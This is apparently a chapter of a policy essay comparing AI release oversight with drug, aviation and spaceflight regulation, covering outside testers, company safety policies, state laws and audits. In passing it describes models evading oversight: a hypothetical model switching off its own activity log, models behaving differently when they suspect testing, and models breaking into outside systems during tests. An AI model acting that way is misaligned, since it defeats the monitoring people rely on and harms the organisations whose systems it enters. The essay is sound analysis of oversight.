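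Despite these differences, AI reviewers face pressures similar to those in the other fields. OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-4o and several rivals, just as Boeing had a schedule for the 737 MAX and competition from Airbus. A fixed date is no less of a problem in AI testing, because testers who do not know what they are looking for need time to follow up surprises.

Outside testers also depend on the companies whose models they test. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside testers, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no money for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. That access is voluntary, so a company could stop inviting a tester whose findings it disliked. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that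 "you have to stay on their good side".

Reports based on non-public information also need OpenAI's approval. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but noted that the company could legally have blocked some of them. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

Boeing's FAA representatives were in some ways less independent than outside AI testers, but they had a power those testers lack. They could refuse to find that an aircraft met the rules, and the process could not properly continue until someone resolved the problem. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic, which had test results from its own staff and from government testers, released the model on 5 February 2026, less than two weeks after Apollo received its first checkpoint.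 By contrast, when an FDA reviewer needs another experiment, the agency can refuse approval until it has the results.

Incomplete information, a major problem in the 737 MAX case, also affects AI testing. During its two-week evaluation, METR relied on written assurances from OpenAI, including one that the company had shared every technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not independently verify these assurances. The FAA had relied on Boeing in much the same way.

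### The case for using the precedents

The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA offers useful lessons because it controls entry to the market, which gives drug companies a commercial reason to meet its demands. The agency has less leverage after approval. The institute also credits the FDA with increasing knowledge about drugs, since companies had little reason to study how their drugs worked until they had to produce evidence. A similar requirement might lead AI companies to learn more about their models.

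But the institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach fits specific uses of AI better than the general models behind them, because a regulator can define what a particular product should do and check whether it does. For the general models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. Carpenter and Ezell similarly consider frontier models a poor match for the FDA's tests.

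Other supporters prefer aircraft certification as a template. A 2024 proposal would require a company to get permission before starting any training run above a certain size. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on the requirements the model had to meet and the tests that would show it met them. After the tests, the regulator would issue a document stating how the company could use the model and what safeguards the company had to maintain.

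This design addresses some of the objections to an FDA for AI. Oversight begins before the model exists, so the regulator could require protection against theft and accidents during development. Requirements can also differ for each model, and supporters expect only the largest and most expensive models to need certification. They acknowledge that companies might secretly use uncertified models internally, and that current tests cannot reliably show that a model is safe. The 737 MAX showed that agreeing on tests in advance does little good if the regulator knows too little to judge them.

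## Remedies inside AI companies

AI companies have written safety policies that partly overlap with the reforms at NASA and Boeing. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the research group GovAI. Some laws now draw on these policies, but the companies still write most of the rules themselves and can change them.

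### Who can hold a release

An AI company could give a group of evaluators and security engineers the same power as NASA's technical authorities, who must agree to any remaining safety risk. The group would own the safety requirements for each model, and nobody could release the model, or let staff use it widely, without the group's signature.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, so on paper the officer could refuse. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and the officer has neither a fixed term nor a separate chain of command. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder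 who was also its chief science officer.

Anthropic's board of directors normally learns of a decision to release a model afterwards. So does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors and is meant to have no financial stake in the company. The two must approve a risk assessment in advance only if it relies heavily on an argument about rivals. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain level of ability, which they thought would be a small burden on the company.

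At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leaders. But OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's weakness is that its directors depend on what managers tell them, as the senior officials at Challenger's readiness review did.

### Pay and staffing

Even after Boeing's reforms, managers could punish its FAA representatives through their pay. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside organization that reviews one of the company's risk assessments must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. The policy's governance rules include no such protection for Anthropic's own evaluators, so they do not prevent a manager responsible for a launch from setting an evaluator's pay. The company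 may prevent this in practice, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and evaluators who own some may gain from a successful launch regardless of who sets their salary.

Anthropic has recently increased its safety staff, whereas NASA cut its own as the flight rate rose before Challenger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. But the executives who reassigned these staff could also move them back. Williams and Freund had proposed that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals.

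### How a doubt reaches the top

One way Anthropic's staff can raise a concern, comparable to NASA's formal dissent, is to comment on a draft risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comments with the draft, and the board and the Trust receive them after the decision. At least 200 employees see the final version without redactions.

Staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Now staff can also choose an executive who does not report to that officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns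 in public.

The second route would have done little for Roger Boisjoly in 1986, since by Mulloy's account the Challenger launch broke no written rule. Similarly, an AI evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe has no breach to report if the company has followed its policy. The board also gets a summary of reports only every quarter, unless the company has confirmed a breach that involves a material safety risk. A doubt raised a week before a release may not reach a director in time. The company could close most of this gap by requiring that any written objection go to the person making the decision, and to one director, before the release.

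### The burden of proof after February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy set capability thresholds and the protections required at each. If the company could not put these protections in place in time, it was supposed to pause.

This put the burden of proof on the company only after it had decided that a model had crossed a threshold. If a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. NASA's rules had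 a similar gap in 2002, which let managers put off dealing with a foam strike by not logging it as an anomaly.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, it gave two main reasons. First, if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could do the company so much harm.

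Under Anthropic's new policy, a developer of a dangerous model should make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause a catastrophe. This is close to the burden of proof the FDA places on drug companies, but Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and will not promise to follow it alone. For some risks, the company expects to meet the standard anyway. It also kept its existing protections and began publishing reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

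Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still preferred it to a promise the company would probably have broken. A commenter on the LessWrong post *responsible scaling policy v3* argued that the old text had clearly been unconditional and called the move to a conditional policy "massive". An honest policy is better than a misleading one, but staff who want to stop a release can no longer point to a public promise to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom that NASA managers also had before both Shuttle accidents.

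### When a rival releases first

Even the old promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously began with strong protections that it could lower if rivals did not match them.

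OpenAI has a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025 on the condition that it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind had said two months earlier that some of its protections might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

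These clauses resemble waivers because they let a company go ahead without meeting its own requirement. But when NASA waived a requirement for a part, it was supposed to have a technical reason to think the part would hold. A rival's release provides no evidence about the company's own model, just as another country's rocket flying with worse seals would not have made Challenger's seals safer.

The argument from rivals is better for some dangers than for others. Suppose that a rival's model gives attackers a 10 percent chance of carrying out a major attack this year. Attackers need only one such model, so a second with the same abilities might raise the chance to 11 percent. Now suppose the danger is that a model causes a disaster by itself, with a 2 percent chance for each model. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

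1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%,

so the second model doubles the risk. A company could reasonably use a rival's release to justify relaxing its filters against misuse, but not its checks for a model that might escape control.

Anthropic's procedure for such cases has some of the features of a good waiver. If the company relies on a comparison with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their models and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison is important to the case, the board and the Trust must approve. The company must also repeat its case in each new risk report, so the exception should not go unreviewed for years as many Shuttle waivers did. Each company could still take the least careful rival as its standard. Standards could then fall a little with every release, a form of normalization of deviance.

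### Testing first, then a date

A company can avoid some schedule pressure by waiting to announce a release date until it has decided which tests a model needs. Anthropic's policy does not require this or set a minimum testing time. When the company uses outside reviewers, it asks them to comment within 30 days, but they may receive the report up to a week after the board does, when executives have already approved it. Their criticism may then come too late to affect the decision. The company says it will try to have the outside reviews finished before the board's.

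In 2024, Anthropic gave its testers more time by extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It disclosed that it had finished an earlier round three days late and that the delay had improved the tests. The longer interval relieved the pressure on testers, but it also allowed a model's abilities to grow for twice as long between tests.

The company went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

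Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

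In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. But he argued that companies now had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period. The pause in general releases best fits the lesson from Starliner, because it ends when the filters are good enough rather than on a set date. The pretraining delay fits only partly, because staff now have a public date to aim for, although Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

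Critics thought the effect would be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses little progress. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of very rapid progress. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

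These estimates show how much the measures slow AI progress, but a waiting period can also give testers time for a safety review. In the earlier model of a squeezed review, testers would have a 21 percent chance of finding a hidden fault in 14 days, 63 percent in 60 days and 78 percent in 90. The longer wait that Amodei wants from Congress would make them about three times as likely to find the fault as the one his company is trying, provided that they spend the time testing.

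### A request for three more weeks

Suppose a company has announced that it will release a model on 1 June. On 25 May, its evaluators report that in three of 200 long tasks, the model switched off a log of its own actions. They do not know why and ask to move the release to 22 June.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model has a serious fault, and that the evaluators would have a 30 percent chance of finding it in three weeks, as in the earlier model. The delay would then have about a 6 percent chance of preventing the harm and would cost the company $50 million. If the fault reached users, the company would bear a fifth of the harm and other people would bear the rest.

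| Harm if the fault reaches users | Average harm prevented by waiting | Company's share of the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| $2 billion | $118 million | $24 million |
| $10 billion | $591 million | $118 million |

If the head of the product decides and counts only the company's money, waiting is worthwhile only in the last row. In the middle row, the product head releases the model even though a delay would prevent harm worth more than twice its cost. Nobody actually knows which row applies. A product head whose bonus depends on the launch will probably ask the evaluators to show that the model is dangerous, but they have only three strange results. The model goes out on 1 June, and the evaluators keep testing it while customers use it.

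A technical authority would start from its own requirement, for instance that nobody may release a model that has interfered with its monitoring until the cause is known. The release would wait without the evaluators having to prove any danger. If they find and correct the cause in a week, the release can go ahead on 8 June. The authority could also grant a written waiver for a limited release on 1 June to customers who do not use the model for long tasks. But it would also hold the full release in the first row, where waiting does more harm than good. The authority also has little reason to stop asking for more time, so it should say at the start what would settle the question. If the model keeps switching off the log at the same rate, 2,000 more tasks would produce about 30 cases, probably enough to look for a pattern.

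In a third arrangement, the authority can hold the release but the chief executive can overrule it on the record. The product head appeals, and the chief executive either accepts the delay or signs a statement that names the unmet requirement and gives a reason for going ahead. The model may still go out on 1 June, since the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. Griffin was in much the same position when he launched STS-121 over two recorded objections. But the chief executive cannot later claim ignorance of the unmet requirement, and if the next model also switches off its log, the evaluators can point to the earlier decision. If the statement has to reach the board before the release, the directors can still intervene.

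Anthropic's current rules are closest to this third arrangement, except that the board would normally learn of the decision afterwards. The third arrangement is reasonable when the company can withdraw the model, because someone can then correct an authority that is too cautious. When the company plans to publish the weights, which it cannot take back, the technical authority should make the final decision.

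### Whether an internal check can survive competition

A company's leaders can abolish any check they have created, and competition gives them a reason to. Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 is the best evidence for this objection. The company gave up its main promise because rivals might not stop, although it says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only if it clearly has the lead. That promise would therefore lapse if competition became closer. Internal checks can also weaken without a commercial rival, as NASA's safety offices did under budget cuts after Challenger.

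By contrast, with the measures of November 2026, Anthropic accepted delays soon after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours at the time that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have raised the price. But the rise suggests that investors will not always punish a short delay.

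Amodei argues that competition can strengthen safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in defending the strategy, but other companies did copy Anthropic's safety policy. They may also follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as an excuse to do this without adding the new reports.

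The size of the delay probably matters most. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead. A company could do that once, perhaps twice, but it could not hold a model for a year without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any company could manage alone. The evidence so far suggests that a determined company can give its testers a few extra weeks. That would be enough for the evaluators in the example, but not for a problem that takes as long to fix as Starliner's thrusters.

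## Remedies imposed from outside AI companies

A company's leaders cannot abolish a rule that a government enforces, but American governments have mostly asked AI companies to accept checks or publish what they do.

### Federal requests and state laws

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a federal test for frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to identify the most capable models. They then ask the developers for up to 30 days of access before the models are first released to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

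Companies can decline to take part in the 30-day review, and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but still had not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

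Reviewers have at most 30 days, so the limit protects the company's schedule more than the reviewers' time. After that the company can go ahead, much as a drug company can start a human trial if the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

On 29 September the leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to review their own risks, use outside auditors and have their boards read the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can still abandon these commitments, although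 breaking a promise made at the White House might embarrass them.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override the state laws or go further than they do. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Congress is also considering independent audits, in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

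### A review clock for AI releases

Suppose Congress created an agency that had to approve each frontier model before release, with review deadlines modelled on the FDA's. The agency would have ten days to check that an application was complete, and a 60-day review would start only once it was complete. The application would have to include all the company's test results, a description of its safeguards and access to the version it meant to release. If the company materially changed the model during the review, the agency would get 30 more days. If the agency missed its deadline, the company still could not release the model.

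Here is how one release might go in 2028:

| Date | Event | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company applies | Clock not started |
| 9 March | The agency returns the application because the hacking tests used an older version | Clock not started |
| 28 March | The agency accepts a corrected application | 27 May |
| 6 May | The company submits a version with more training in coding, which scores higher on the hacking tests | 26 June |
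| 20 June | Reviewers find that the model sometimes switches off its activity log during long tasks | 26 June |
| 26 June | The agency is not ready to decide, so the model stays unreleased | Overdue |
| 10 July | The agency approves the model for short tasks and orders a study of long ones | Decided |

The process takes 131 days. If the company had sent a complete application on 1 March and not changed the AI model, the decision would have been due by 10 May. The extension gives reviewers 51 days with the new version instead of 21. Under the earlier model of a squeezed review, the extra time raises their chance of finding a hidden fault from 30 to 57 percent. A company that wants a quick decision therefore has a reason to finish its AI model before applying.

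Reviewers could still rush as the deadline approached, as they seem to have done at the FDA. To reduce the pressure, the law could let them miss the deadline if they told the company what remained to be settled and a senior official set a new deadline. Congress could also judge the agency by how many approved models later caused harm, not only by whether it met its deadlines. Without any pressure to decide, though, a cautious agency could keep asking for more tests.

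A more serious objection is that the clock could discourage repairs. A company that found a safety fault in the seventh week might keep quiet, because submitting a repaired version would add 30 days to the review. The agency could allow a shorter check for changes meant only to make the model safer. But retraining a model to correct one behavior can alter others, so reviewers would have to test more than the repair. They could rerun the automated tests in a few days and ask for the full extension only if the results had changed.

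The company could also use the model internally throughout the clock's 131 days, even though harm can occur before release, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to require would cover only one internal use, developing more capable models. The agency would need a separate, earlier check of security at the company before the company's employees could use a new model widely.

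### Auditors whom the developer chooses

A government can rely on others to check models instead of checking every one itself, as the FAA relies on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's aircraft. Illinois will be the first state to require something similar for AI. Its law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

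An Illinois auditor will be more independent than Boeing's representatives. The auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must also provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. If Boeing had owed its reviewers a similar duty, they might have learned that MCAS had been made stronger.

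But the auditor has a narrower job, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as checking the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The company writes its own safety framework and can make it weak enough to comply with easily, so the auditor might correctly report that a company had followed all its rules while releasing a dangerous model. An annual audit may also come after several releases, whereas a Boeing representative can withhold a finding that the aircraft needs for certification.

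The developer also chooses the auditor. Suppose a company has a serious failing, and each of three auditors would have a 70 percent chance of reporting it. If the state assigned one at random, the company would have a 30 percent chance of a clean report. If the company could sound out all three and hire the most lenient, its chance would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict of interest among auditors who check factories for pollution in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The conflict of interest is the same at AI companies, although judging their safety controls is harder than measuring smoke.

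Several of the 2020 aviation safeguards would fit these audits. The state could approve each auditor, as the FAA now approves Boeing's representatives. It could also fine managers personally for pressing an auditor to finish before a launch, and protect the auditor's right to speak to officials directly. Developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any Illinois agency to see them. If a company redacted a serious finding as a trade secret, the state might have no right to read it.

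The FAA's duty to check key assumptions before it delegates is the safeguard that fits AI least well. An equivalent would be to check whether a model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested. A state agency would need its own AI researchers to do that.

Illinois also requires companies to keep an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general, which lets them bypass managers who want to release the model.

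### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work shows what an outside reviewer can find and how the company under review can limit it. On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong goals had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

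Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after showing the review to the company. But they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were better able to judge its argument than to check its facts.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks.

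The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such disagreement is useful because a company can avoid its stricter rules by deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, but METR can only publish its opinion.

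Readers could not check much of that opinion. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep information from rival developers, though METR could say that the redactions existed and whether they mattered. A government reviewer could see the same confidential evidence without the company deciding what to publish, but the public would still have to trust the reviewer.

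*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. METR has criticized Anthropic in public while depending on it for access, which partly addresses the concern about independence but not the one about authority. Both of its reviews also appeared more than three months after the models they covered were released, so they could not have delayed those releases.

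### Powers after release

Since no review will find every fault, a regulator also needs powers over models already in use. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model, run its own evaluations of the model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The American state laws rely mainly on fines.

The mildest of these powers is the power to order a study. Drug companies have often taken years to finish such studies, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so the order needs a short deadline and a consequence for missing it. In the example above, the agency could allow long tasks only after the company delivered its study, which would give the company a commercial reason to finish it.

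Restricting a model is often better than withdrawing it. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can switch off one ability, limit it to vetted users or return everyone to the previous version, perhaps within hours. Deciding to impose a restriction is harder. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying while it waited for more evidence, and an AI regulator could hesitate in the same way once millions of people depended on a model. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating in the approval which events would trigger a restriction.

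These powers mostly fail if the company has published the model's weights. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded them, and 99.9 percent obey an order to delete their copies. Ten people would still have the weights, and any of them could make more copies or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A regulator could still order websites to stop distributing the weights and large data centers to stop running them, but this would hinder casual users far more than determined attackers with their own computers.

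A regulator could require a company to offer a model only through its own computers for six months before publishing the model's weights. Ordinary use would reveal some faults while the company could still correct them. This period would not show what people could do with the model after retraining it, so testers would have to examine that separately.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

To use any of these powers, a regulator has to know that something has gone wrong. The deadlines for telling it vary widely:

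| Rules | Time to report after the company learns of an incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from a voluntary code. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report these incidents without undue delay.

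A short reporting deadline is useful when other people can still protect themselves. If a model has broken into one hospital's computers, a report within three days might help a second hospital protect itself, but one after 15 days might not. But the company may know little after three days. A rule can provide both early warning and full details if it allows a brief first report and requires the company to complete it later.

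The deadline matters only once the company notices the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some records, and it then found the fourth.

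That fourth incident happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The people who approved the release therefore did not know that the model had broken into a real system. Compared with a delay of seven months, the difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters little. A law could require companies to keep such records and search them regularly, especially before a release. Searches on a large scale are feasible, since Anthropic later searched about 481 million records. It found no further incidents as serious.

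California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. Such near misses are valuable because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, as the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash might have done.

AI companies usually investigate their own incidents, as NASA's Commercial Crew Program did after Starliner's crewed flight. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The transportation board can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or write regulations, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend. An AI board would need the same power to demand evidence, and companies would have to preserve the model version involved and its records.

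A close precedent for such a board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up to investigate major hacking incidents. It could not compel companies to testify, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress could give an AI board legal powers and its members fixed terms, making the board harder for a president to close. Companies would object to handing over trade secrets, but the board could publish the cause of an accident without revealing how to build the model.

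### The case against outside rules

A government agency might not have enough experts to use its powers well. The FAA may have had too few specialists on the 737 MAX, and few AI researchers work for the government. An agency that did not understand a model could approve whatever the company proposed or delay the release without good reason. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would ease the shortage, but the agency would still need enough experts of its own to judge their advice.

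A review of two to four months can also do harm. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, hospitals and banks could use it to repair their own, and the delay would leave them exposed for longer. The agency could let selected organizations use the model for defense during the review. The federal framework's "trusted partners" have a similar purpose, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Companies could therefore suspect favoritism, as they did with the FDA's priority vouchers.

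Fixed costs favor large companies. If preparing for a review costs $20 million, that is 1 percent of the budget for a $2 billion model but 40 percent for a $50 million one. New York limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small companies, but it could exempt one that trains a dangerous model cheaply and publishes the weights. A threshold based on standard test results would correspond more closely to the danger, if small companies could run the tests cheaply.

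The hardest objection to answer is that an American law would not restrain every rival abroad. If it applied to every company selling in the United States, it would not put American companies at a disadvantage against each other or against foreign companies in the American market. But it would not slow a foreign government's work on its own models or stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell expect international agreement to matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

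Drug regulation offers some evidence against the fear that countries will compete by weakening their rules. European drug regulators were once less strict than the FDA, but they moved toward its standards and many observers now consider them the stricter of the two. Because drug companies wanted to sell in the United States, the FDA had influence over tests done elsewhere. Regulators in a large market could have similar influence over AI companies that sell there, but not over a military program or a company that gives its model away.
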